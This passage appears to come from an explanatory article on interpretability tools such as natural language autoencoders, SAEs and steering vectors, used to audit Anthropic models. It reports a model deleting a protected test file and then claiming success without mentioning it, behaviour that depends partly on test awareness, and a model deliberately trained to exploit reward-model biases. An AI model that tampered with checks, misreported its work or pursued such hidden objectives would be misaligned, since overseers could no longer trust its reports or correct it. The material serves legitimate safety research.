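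Anthropic also used supervised directions to test whether the awareness affected behaviour. Subtracting three related vectors from an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Control vectors made from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or no clear effects. The model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend partly on the three related vectors, though the steered model still misbehaved less than its two unsteered predecessors.

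The tools can also give conflicting results. In one training task, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found SAE features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and it suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. It's also possible that the verbalizer picked up the idea of a grader from the task's instructions, which mentioned a reward for passing tests.

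### Auditing a model with a hidden fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools on a fault with a known cause. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score replies during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to find both the odd behaviour and its cause.

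Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help under any condition. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that linked chocolate to reward models. Neither tool's training data included the invented documents, but the autoencoder had started from a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further advantage. With access to data from every stage of training, they looked mainly in the later stages, and the autoencoder improved their success rate.

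The method generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A probe or an SAE can scan far more text, so developers could use one to choose which passages to describe.
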